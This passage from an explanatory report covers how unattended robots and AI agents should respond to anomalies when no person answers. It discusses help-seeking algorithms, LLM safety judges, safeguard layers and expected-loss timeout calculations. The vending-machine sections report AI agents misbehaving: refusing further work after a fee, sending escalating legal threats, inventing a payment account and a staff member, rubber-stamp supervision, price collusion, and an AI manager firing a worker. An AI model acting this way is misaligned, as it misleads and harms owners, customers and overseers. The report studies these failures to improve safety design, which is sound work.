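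The positive result requires the mentor to follow a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help whenever the algorithm proposes an action that the mentor has never recommended in a sufficiently similar situation. Both the gap *R* and the share of steps on which the agent asks then approach zero as *T* grows. Longer runs require a stricter threshold for similarity. With one measurement per situation, the permitted distance shrinks from 0.01 for a run of 1,000 steps to 0.0001 for a million.

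The 2024 paper compares the agent with the mentor only in situations the agent meets, so an agent that drives into a dead end looks fine as long as the mentor could do no better there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by letting the mentor start from the same place and follow its own path. They also added ordinary rewards, so the agent has to be useful as well as safe. They proved that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help still approaches zero.

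"Approaches zero" can be slow. The table shows how the share of steps with a question scales for a run of a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Measurements describing each situation | 2024 result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

These figures show a trend and aren't predictions for a real machine, but the trend is discouraging because describing a driverless car's situation takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues state that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

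Their algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from the familiar ones. This is the part of the theory most relevant to anomalies, because an agent that could measure that distance correctly would notice the cleaning chemical in the drink bottle. KnowNo has no such check, but detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still an open problem.

### Abstaining when there is no mentor

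The 2025 paper ends by noting that a mentor may not always be available. Liaw and Plaut (2025) address that case in *Learning When Not to Learn*, arguing that a machine may need to behave safely by itself in the short term even if help will arrive eventually.

The agent can either commit, which means following a policy that works well in familiar situations, or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero. The reward for committing is at most 1, has no lower limit, and changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

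The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides the situations into small regions and records how committing turns out in each. It stops committing in a region once even an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative. For any fixed mix of situations, its average reward per step approaches that of always making the better choice.

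An action inside the boundary can still do harm. The boundary's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, or about 14 for a million steps. If the reward can fall by 1 for each unit of distance, one mistake near the edge could lose about 14 times as much reward as the best action can gain. Liaw and Plaut accept this because the agent can still recover from a loss of that size over a long run, but an owner might not accept it.

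They also prove that an agent that commits at the first step in every situation can have an infinite expected loss, and that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can safely learn when committing would be beneficial. In that case, the agent should always abstain.

Abstaining works without anyone to answer, but it requires a safe state. A gas platform can reach one by closing its valves, but a robotaxi in a live traffic lane and a winged drone in flight have no safe state. The agent also learns nothing from abstaining, so at an unattended site it would take a later visit to find out that an alarm was false.

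### Research on costly, delayed and missing answers

Some recent work treats a person's attention as limited. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies software that passes decisions to experts whose accuracy and availability change with workload and fatigue. In the hardest setting, an expert can drift from always being right to answering at random. Most of the experiments penalize each consultation a tenth as much as an error. Under those penalties, a machine that could decide alone with no penalty except for errors should ask only if the answer cuts its chance of error by more than ten percentage points.

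*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats asking an expert and following the answer as separate decisions. Its software estimates whether an answer is worth the fee before paying for it, and learns how to correct each expert's answers. A control room could use a similar method to correct for an operator who approves restarts too readily, as long as someone later records which approvals were mistakes.

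A robot has more difficulty when a question goes unanswered than when it knows no expert is available, because it can't tell whether the person is busy, the link is down, or the reply is a few seconds away. *FlyKites* (2025) addresses the link problem for teams of robots that explore areas with poor communications and sometimes need an operator to identify an object or take over the controls. In its method, help counts as complete only if a chain of robots has connected the one in trouble to the operator for as long as the task takes. If each radio reaches 50 metres, a robot 300 metres away needs five others between it and the operator, and those five have to stay in position until the help is finished.

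There seems to be very little research on what a robot should do after it has asked and nobody has replied. The main methods either assume an answer or avoid needing one:

| Method | When it turns to a person | What silence would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | More than one option remains, or none | No chosen action |
| Yuan and colleagues | Several movements remain, or none is suitable | An unclear instruction, or a task the robot can't do |
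| Zhao and colleagues | The interval around a movement is too wide | An interval that stops adapting |
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor might do much better, or every plan has a worst case of zero | Possibly an arbitrary action |
| Plaut and colleagues | The situation is unlike any in which the mentor recommended the action | An action with no safety guarantee |
| Liaw and Plaut | Never | The agent abstains anyway |

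An engineer who uses one of the first five on an unattended machine has to add a timeout default. The options that KnowNo keeps could help the engineer choose it. Suppose the robot has asked about the two bowls and nobody has answered. Heating the plastic bowl when the person wanted the metal one causes a complaint, while heating the metal bowl when the person wanted the plastic one may cause a fire. Leaving both on the counter causes a cold meal at worst. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, the robot would leave the bowls alone or heat the plastic one, depending on whether the owner considers a cold meal or a complaint worse.

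This combination is untested, and it would share KnowNo's weakness with anomalies, because the robot would misjudge the worst case if its short list left out the real danger. How long the robot should wait before using the default is a separate calculation that depends on whether harm or an answer is likely to come first.

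## Language models making the decision in a person's place

When a robot requests help and nobody replies, it could query a language model instead. The model is available at any hour, and its training covers far more situations than engineers can write rules for. But its answer can take several seconds, and a drone or car keeps moving in the meantime.

### How a robot can buy time for a slow answer

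*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) divides the judgement into two stages. A fast detector checks only whether a scene is unusual. If it is, a slower language model decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to one of several safe alternatives.

The detector converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Descriptions with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity. In the simplest version,

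anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any stored scene from normal operation)

Engineers set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes, each compared with all the others, score at or below it. About 5% of normal scenes therefore trigger the detector by design. At ten checks a second, that would mean an average of one false alarm every two seconds if the scenes were independent. Successive camera views are very similar, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, but there could still be many. The robot's response to an alarm therefore needs to cause little disruption if the alarm is false.

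In the simulations, a delivery drone's route planner repeatedly calculated its normal route and an emergency route to each of two landing areas, a car park and a field. The emergency routes had to be identical for the first *K* seconds, the longest the language model might take to answer, and reach their landing areas within *T* seconds. The normal route shared its first step with them, so the drone could always switch to an emergency route.

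After an alarm, the drone follows the shared stretch while it waits for the model's answer. It usually slows down so that it can still reach either area. With *K* = 1.5 and *T* = 4, an answer that takes the full 1.5 seconds leaves the drone 2.5 seconds to reach the chosen area. If the model classifies the scene as harmless, the drone resumes its normal route.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the area the model chooses within *T* seconds plus one time step. The proof assumes that at least one emergency route exists at the start, that the equations describe the drone correctly, and that the answer arrives within *K* seconds. In effect, the drone stays in states from which it can recover using any of several backups, and it must fly more slowly to do so when the model takes longer to answer.

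### Speed against accuracy

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area the model had chosen. It did so in only 23% of them with a planner that kept emergency routes available but ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that looked for a route only after detecting danger. These figures don't measure whether the model chose well. Sinha and colleagues tested that separately by giving models written descriptions of unusual scenes from the flights of an imaginary air taxi:

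| Model | Chose a fallback when the scene was dangerous | Chose a fallback when it was harmless | Average time to answer in the drone hardware tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% | 18.9 seconds |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% | 3.1 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering at once | 97% | 54% | Not reported |
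| Llama 2, answering at once | 52% | 46% | Not reported |

GPT-4, the most accurate option, took six times as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning. At its average speed of 2.5 metres a second, the simulated drone would travel about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

In one experiment, a real drone using GPT-3.5 Turbo had to land on a red box to make a delivery. When another drone was already on the red box, the delivery drone diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it hovered in a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the anomaly detector, but the model correctly let the landing continue. A rule that aborted for every unfamiliar object would have stopped the delivery unnecessarily.

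In a driving simulation, the best version of the detector flagged 95% of anomalous scenes and 5% of normal ones, but it was given perfect lists of the objects present. Another version worked directly from images, and its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when its stored scenes came only from other routes, because it reacted to unfamiliar scenery. Even with the best version, the two stages together would catch about 85% of dangerous anomalies, if the detector's 95% and GPT-4's 89% applied to the same machine and their errors were independent.

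Sinha and colleagues do not specify what the robot should do if the language model's answer comes late. A timeout default would be fairly easy to add to their design, because the drone already has routes to its landing areas and could take a preselected one when the *K* seconds run out. The default matters because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers came over a network that could fail.

Later tests of language models as safety judges gave mixed results. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard, a safeguard that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out, reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) cites a harder test, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 (2025), in which models had to combine what they saw with physics and the limits of a particular robot's body. Every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and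 Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do much better. Smaller models that could run on board a robot scored worse than large ones in the cloud, so the conflict between speed and accuracy remained.

### Vending-Bench and the delivery that had not arrived

The drone's language model could only choose from a short list. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave models much broader authority by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could search the web, email suppliers, set prices, and instruct a second AI agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the model could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

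Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, usually for a trivial reason. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods would not arrive until later in the day. The attempt failed. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the models often did something else:

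- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** announced that it was closing the business, although it had enough money for more than 230 days of fees. When the $2 charges continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI (by simulated email) and refused to do any more work.
- **Claude 3.5 Haiku** checked the stock once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then emailed legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
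- **o3-mini** started typing out descriptions of its actions instead of using its tools, and accomplished nothing for about 1,300 messages.

Leaving a vending machine empty for a day costs a $2 fee and some lost sales, which makes it a much better safe state than a robotaxi has in traffic. But nobody had defined it as the fallback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improvised a halt that stopped sales but not the daily fee, then treated the fee as a new emergency.

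A full memory doesn't explain these failures. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after the model identified that it had tried to stock the machine before the date on the delivery email.

### A real shop with an AI supervisor

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, in a project with Andon Labs. The shop lost money. For a time the model told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and when a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it said it would put on a blue blazer and deliver products in person.

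After employees pointed out that this was impossible, the model sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting with security, where it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or exactly how the model recovered, so nobody could turn that recovery into a dependable fallback.

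Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. It was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it missed many of the same problems. For example, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

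If a shopkeeper made ten harmful proposals, an independent supervisor that misses one in ten would let one through. This chief executive would let about nine through if it approved harmful proposals as often as it approved lenient ones.

People could also deceive the models. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. The seven machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) weren't fully unattended either. They were in company offices, and the AI agents running them made all the business decisions but could pay the company's staff to restock the shelves.

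### What newer models do better

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of progress. In its simulation, five recent models each ran 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. All 15 runs, three per model, ended with more money than they started with.

In one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock machines with products the warehouse had run out of while an order was still on its way. The software rejected all 49 requests. The model then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the 2025 models had failed to do. Fifteen runs without a collapse are good evidence of improvement, but they are still compatible with a collapse rate of up to about 18%.

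However, the newer models don't always retain a correction. GLM-5.3-Flash requested more units of a product than the warehouse had, corrected the mistake, and then made the same requests five days later.

A simple program that used standard inventory formulas also did better than four of the five models. It finished with 211,000 yuan, while those four averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 309,000. This result favours leaving routine decisions to rules and calling on a model for exceptions, unless the model is clearly better at the routine work too.

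Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the original test. The new version lasts a full simulated year and adds delays and adversarial suppliers. In a competitive test reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. The models could email one another and began to coordinate prices, which would be illegal for competing companies in the US. A model can therefore run a business competently and still do things its owner would never approve.

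Results with real money are weaker. In August 2026 Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote and needed a reminder. A machine's timeout default belongs in fixed software because a model may not retrieve it from its notes when needed.

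Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three leading models start real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business received $1,000 and no human help, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A new business can easily lose money in its first three days, so the losses are little evidence of how the models handle anomalies. The ranking illustrates a problem with scoring unattended machines, since one that does almost nothing can look like the best.

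### Two proposals for governing robots

Eide and Holt propose a system called ARC, under which a robot would need separate permission for each type of task at each site. Whenever something goes wrong, the robot must follow a fixed fallback ladder:

1. Secure anything it is holding.
2. Announce its status.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
5. Wait for that person to intervene.

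The third step should leave the robot somewhere safe, which makes waiting a more reasonable last step than it would otherwise be. But ARC sets no time limit on the wait, and the safe position may not stay safe. The third step can also do harm if the robot has knocked someone over. Withdrawing automatically could injure that person further, as happened in the Cruise crash, so the ladder needs an exception for possible contact with a person.

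A robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it could work with less supervision in a place such as a care home. It would also have to handle at least 98% of exceptions by the ladder and have no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss. Eide and Holt say nobody has validated these thresholds empirically.

Some of their weaknesses are easy to calculate. In exactly 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently and the expected number is *m*, the chance of passing that part of the test is

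P(0 or 1 interventions) = e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*)

A robot that needs help exactly as often as permitted has *m* = 1 and passes 74% of the time. One that needs help twice as often passes 41% of the time. In a 1,600-hour trial, the second robot would pass only about 10% of the time, so a longer trial would be much better at screening out robots that need help too often.

Qin and colleagues propose a separate layer of software between the language model and the robot. This layer checks each action against explicit rules, monitors the action as the robot carries it out, and can pause, stop or reverse it, or hand over to a person. In simulation, it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%.

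They also prove that no action can bypass the checks, but not that the checks give the right answer. Some unauthorised actions got through, probably because the checks wrongly approved them.

The layer detected 61.3% of violations during execution, but this figure mostly reflects the sensitivities the researchers chose for the simulated detectors. They set these at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in four equally common environments, for an average of 60%. Repeated checks can raise the detection rate. At 60% sensitivity, three independent checks would catch 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of violations, but a camera that can't see a person will usually miss them on all three.

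Qin and colleagues varied the sensitivity from zero to 100% and found that detection rose from zero to 96.4%. This tests how their software responds to better detectors, but not how good a real robot's detectors would be. No one has tested ARC's thresholds in a comparable way, even in simulation.

### How much authority to give the model

The best argument for using a language model is that no list of rules can cover every situation. Engineers might program an air taxi to avoid a blocked landing pad but forget about a pad on a burning building. A model can recognise from a description that the burning building is dangerous and that a keyboard on the ground is harmless. When no person can answer in time, the realistic alternative is often a fixed default that can't recognise either.

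The argument against letting a language model decide in a person's place is that a wrong answer can be as fluent and specific as a right one, as with the shopkeeper's payment account. CISA warns against using such models for safety decisions for this reason.

A short list of permitted responses limits the damage a model can do. A vending agent restricted to checking the stock again, pausing purchases or messaging its owner could not have threatened a supplier. Separate software can check that each option is physically possible and apply a default if the model doesn't answer. However, the model can't use a good solution that isn't on the list.

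The model also needs information that the controller has not already misinterpreted. In Sinha and colleagues' drone, an object detector wrote the descriptions for both stages, so the language model could not consider anything the detector missed. If Cruise's robotaxi had given a language model only the description "side impact" and followed its decision, the car might well have pulled over. It would have been much more likely to stay still if the model had received the left side camera's picture of the woman's legs.

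## Calculating whether to stop, degrade, continue or wait

A controller with a short list of permitted responses must still choose one. Engineers can compare the responses by expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying the size of each possible bad outcome by its probability and adding the results.

*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) recommends this method for driverless cars and takes an example from a Google patent. A car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view but might cause a collision. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Other possible collisions and lost sensor data bring the total to 8. If the car is about to turn right, changing lanes also interferes with the turn, which adds 50.

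These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the result depends on the probabilities. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian were 0.1%, the expected penalty for that outcome alone would be 100.

### The expected loss of each response

Suppose an unattended pump starts to vibrate in a way its controller doesn't recognise. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the anomaly is real, meaning that the pump will fail if it keeps running at full speed.
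- *H* is the harm if it fails.
- *S* is the harm done by stopping, including lost production.
- *D* is the value lost by degrading, here by running at half speed.
- *q* is the fraction of the danger that remains at half speed.

If halting prevents the failure completely, the expected losses are

continue: *pH*

degrade: *D* + *qpH*

halt: *S*

With invented values of *H* = $1,000,000, *S* = $40,000, *D* = $5,000 and *q* = 0.2, the best response changes as *p* rises:

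| Probability that the anomaly is real | Continue | Degrade | Halt | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5,200 | $40,000 | Continue |
| 5% | $50,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 | Degrade |
| 40% | $400,000 | $85,000 | $40,000 | Halt |

Continuing is best when *p* is below *D* ÷ [(1 − *q*)*H*], or about 0.6%. Halting is best when *p* is above (*S* − *D*) ÷ (*qH*), or 17.5%. Degrading is best between those values, a range wide enough that the controller often doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*.

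Comparing different kinds of harm requires a common unit. Goodall quotes US government values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. By those values, a stopped car that delays 100 people for half an hour does $665 of harm, equivalent to a 1 in 14,000 chance of a death. A car that might have somebody underneath it should therefore stay stopped even if the chance is small, unless it is also blocking an ambulance.

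Goodall has reservations about such calculations. Using them can shift risk from one group of people to another without anyone's consent, and a near-certain death counts the same as a large number of small risks. Goodall suggests giving a death more weight as it becomes more certain.

### The risk of standing still

For a pump, *S* is mostly lost production. For a car, it includes the danger of stopping and of standing still afterwards. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, argues that a car should choose its stopping place by the combined risk of the manoeuvre and the final position. A simple way to write this is

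*S* = *M* + *st*

where *M* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *s* is the risk added by each minute of standing still, and *t* is the number of minutes until the car moves again or somebody removes it.

Suppose stopping in the lane has a manoeuvre risk of 1 unit and adds 2 units for each minute the car stays there, while reaching the shoulder has a manoeuvre risk of 10 units and then adds 0.1 a minute. Stopping in the lane has the lower total risk only if the car is removed within about 4.7 minutes. Ackermann found that metrics for both kinds of risk are still lacking, so nobody can yet do this calculation with reliable numbers.

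Ackermann's fallback, Safe Halt, is designed to reach the better stopping place even after a serious failure. During normal driving, the main planner keeps preparing an emergency path from the car's current position to a stopping place. If the main planner or sensors fail, a separate set of sensors monitors that path. The car brakes to a crawl in its lane, follows the path and stops at the end. It can slow for an obstacle but can't leave the path.

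To evaluate Safe Halt, Ackermann worked out which combinations of faults it should cover, derived requirements, and built a version for the prototype vehicles of a German research project. On a closed site, a slow-moving prototype stopped for a dummy shaped like the back of a car and drove on after testers pulled the dummy away. The system met most of its requirements, but Ackermann had to revise the original hypothesis that it would make a car fail-safe "without any limitations". Safe Halt can't read traffic lights, and depends on working steering, brakes and positioning, and on another system to activate it. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they involved few kinds of objects and no public roads, so they don't measure how much risk it removes.

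After a stop, a remote operator may have to make the same comparison again. Kröger and Brettin warn that moving a stranded car to a better place can make things worse if the link fails on the way or other drivers expect the car to stay put. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. They suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive where a fallback stop would leave it in that situation, even if it can normally handle the road.

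### Waiting as a race

A machine that keeps running while it waits for approval is in a race between the harm and the answer. Let *h* be the rate at which harm arrives and *r* the rate at which an answer arrives. If both rates are constant and the two events are independent, the chance of harm in any short interval is proportional to *h* and the chance of an answer is proportional to *r*. The probability that harm comes first is therefore

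*h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

If harm takes 60 minutes on average and an answer takes 5, then *h* = 1/60 and *r* = 1/5, and harm comes first one time in 13. If answers also take 60 minutes on average, harm comes first half the time. If no answer ever comes, harm is eventually certain.

A constant rate of harm suits a danger that could strike at any moment, such as another car hitting a stopped one, but not a battery that runs flat after a known time. If harm arrives after exactly 60 minutes and answers still take 5 minutes on average, the chance of no answer in time is e^(−12), or about one in 160,000. The average time to harm is the same in both cases, but waiting is far safer when the deadline is known. The machine can wait until there is just enough time left for the default to take effect, as in the calculation of the switching temperature for an overheating room.

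### When a timeout default should act

If harm and answers each arrive at a constant rate, a machine that has waited ten minutes without either faces the same prospects as when it asked. If waiting was worthwhile then, it still is, so under this assumption a timeout would never be useful.

Timeouts are useful because silence is evidence that nobody is going to answer. Let *u* be the probability that somebody is available, and let *A* be the average loss once a person has answered. The default is to halt, at a loss of *S*. Each extra minute of waiting adds an expected loss of about *h*(*H* − *S*) and brings an expected saving of about *ur*(*S* − *A*). The machine should keep waiting only while

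*ur*(*S* − *A*) > *h*(*H* − *S*)

After *t* minutes of silence, the odds that somebody is available shrink to e^(−*rt*) times their initial value, so the left side falls while the right side stays the same. The controller should take the default action when the two sides are equal.

Suppose a less dangerous pump has *H* = $100,000, *S* = $40,000 and *A* = $5,000. Harm takes 60 minutes on average, and an answer takes 5 minutes on average if somebody is available. The probability that somebody is available, *u*, starts at 90%. Waiting costs $1,000 a minute and saves $7,000 × *u* a minute, so the machine should stop waiting when *u* falls to one in seven. By then the odds that somebody is available have gone from 9 to 1 in favour to 6 to 1 against, a factor of 54. This takes 5 × ln 54, or about 20 minutes, without an answer.

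| Change to the example | When the default should act |
|---|---|
| None | After 20 minutes |
| Only a 50% chance that somebody is available | After 9 minutes |
| Answers take 60 minutes on average | At once |
| The harm would be $1,000,000 | At once |

In the last two rows, the controller should halt the pump and then ask for help. In the original example, waiting with a 20-minute timeout has an expected loss of about $17,000, compared with about $21,000 for waiting with no timeout and $40,000 for halting at once.

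The calculation also leaves out the evidence from the absence of harm. After 20 minutes without harm, the alarm is somewhat more likely to be false, which favours waiting a little longer. The reply rate can also change during the wait. In a surge of requests like the one during the San Francisco blackout, a controller still using a five-minute reply time might wait 20 minutes when it should act at once.

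Designers also have to decide how the software should handle an invalid reply from a model. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model chooses among numbered manoeuvres for a ship after an anomaly alert. If its reply isn't in the required format, the software treats it as a choice to hold position. An invalid reply therefore can't leave the ship without a command, although holding position could be the wrong default in a busy channel.

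### Rare anomalies and false alarms

The probability *p* in these formulas is not the accuracy of the detector. Suppose a real anomaly occurs in one of every 10,000 hours of operation. The detector catches 99% of them and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. In a million hours there are 100 real anomalies, of which it catches 99, and 9,999 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

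99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

For the $1,000,000 pump, the best response to such an alarm is to degrade. Halting every time would cost $40,000 per alarm, and about 99 of every 100 halts would be false trips. If a second detector with the same accuracy also raises the alarm, *p* rises to nearly 50% and halting becomes the best response. This assumes that the detectors fail independently, which is often untrue in sensor voting too.

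A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real anomalies. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that operators explicitly weigh missed detections, false alarms, detection delays and the workload of the people who review alarms against one another. The paper is conceptual and gives no threshold values, but the same example shows how to apply its advice. Suppose a stricter setting catches 90 of the 100 real anomalies and gives only 1,000 false alarms. The sensitive setting catches nine more anomalies but gives about 9,000 more false alarms. It is worthwhile only if handling a false alarm does less than a thousandth of the harm that catching a real anomaly prevents. A cooling plant that can switch to its older controller with little disruption might meet that condition, while a platform that needs a helicopter visit after each shutdown probably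 would not.

If staffing stays the same, a more sensitive alarm threshold slows responses to real alarms because people must also check more false ones. At five minutes per alarm, the sensitive setting takes about 840 hours of staff time and the stricter one about 90.

Dai and colleagues also propose strengthening the response as evidence accumulates. When a reading crosses a hard limit, the system loses some of its permitted actions. If the breach persists, it switches to a conservative policy. In a sustained high-risk state, it needs a person's authorisation before committing to an action.

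### Many machines acting on one signal

Expected losses can be added across machines only if one machine's loss doesn't depend on what the others do. Stopped cars don't meet this condition because they block one another. Tandon and colleagues report that in the 2023 North Beach incident, the robotaxis clustered in travel lanes and blocked street access in a neighbourhood with narrow streets.

Suppose each stopped car does $100 of harm by itself, and each pair of stopped cars does another $1 because they obstruct each other. If *n* cars stop, the total is

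100*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

If each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of stopping needlessly and the false alarms are independent, about eight cars stop on average and the expected loss is about $830. If all the cars act on the same signal, there is a 1% chance that all 800 stop, which would cost about $400,000. The average number of stopped cars is still eight, but the expected loss is about $4,000, nearly five times as high.

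A threshold that is right for one car can therefore be too sensitive for a fleet. An operator could require a second, independent signal before many cars halt, or could send the cars to different places. Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several stranded vehicles. But directing the cars centrally requires a working link, so each car also needs a suitable plan on board in case the shared cause is a network failure.

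### When nobody knows the probability

The main objection to all these calculations is that the probabilities are least certain when an anomaly is new. A pump company may have records of a thousand worn bearings but none of the vibration its controller has just detected. Goodall acknowledges that some risk analyses rely on educated guesses. For the $1,000,000 pump, the controller should continue if the guessed probability is 0.5% and halt if it is 20%, and there may be no evidence to choose between those guesses.

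A controller can plan for the worst case. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a simple version for a driverless racing car. Several checks run at once, and if they disagree, the car follows the most conservative result. An emergency stop takes priority over degraded driving, which takes priority over normal driving. Dai and colleagues favour a more flexible rule that picks the response whose worst outcome across a range of plausible conditions is best, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does.

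For the pump, if *p* could be anything up to 10%, the worst expected loss is $100,000 for continuing, $25,000 for degrading and $40,000 for halting, so under this rule the controller degrades. If *p* could be as high as 50%, it halts. The rule doesn't require a single value of *p*, but somebody still has to choose the top of the range. Dai and colleagues suggest setting the range from past periods of stress, which may contain nothing like the new anomaly. If designers make the range very wide to be safe, the machine will stop too often to be useful.

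A worst-case rule also has to include the worst case of stopping. This can be severe if the robot is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous, which are the examples *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives.

Another reply is to prefer actions that the machine can undo. Suppose that pausing the pump for an hour costs $4,000 and lets somebody check it by camera and settle whether the danger is real. If *p* is 10%, the expected loss is

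$4,000 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $8,000

because the pump needs a full halt only one time in ten. This is much better than the $25,000 for degrading. The advantage comes from what the check reveals, so if nobody can inspect the pump, the pause costs $4,000 and leaves the same decision to make an hour later.

Some pauses are also harder to undo than they look. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes can then drive on, but it can't undo the delay to the patient's care. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot arm carrying a heavy load may need to secure it before stopping, and that returning to normal operation should require evidence that the cause is gone. A machine that can't obtain that evidence can't safely reverse its pause, even if it is able to restart.

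Designers can also choose the response in advance, when they have time to think and test. Safe Halt works this way. Ackermann argues that a monitor doesn't have to identify the exact combination of faults, because detecting that something is wrong is enough to activate the fallback. This handles uncertainty about the cause well, provided that the monitor detects the anomaly and the planned response is suitable.

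Testing can support only part of that condition. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), formal methods can guarantee that a controller switches to the correct fallback after a detected fault, such as the loss of satellite navigation. It is much harder to extend that guarantee to a real vehicle making an emergency stop at high speed. Fixed rules can also conflict, and Goodall warns that a car whose rules recommend no action may stop, which is often unsafe on a fast road.

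A fixed response can also be wrong for the surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre chosen without analysing the environment should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over and the Predator B's lost-link route did harm or failed because neither controller first checked that the planned response suited the situation. Designers can add such checks only for conditions they have thought of. Gao and colleagues suggest using near misses and rejected actions to find weaknesses that ordinary measures of success don't reveal, which could expose a missing check before it causes an accident.
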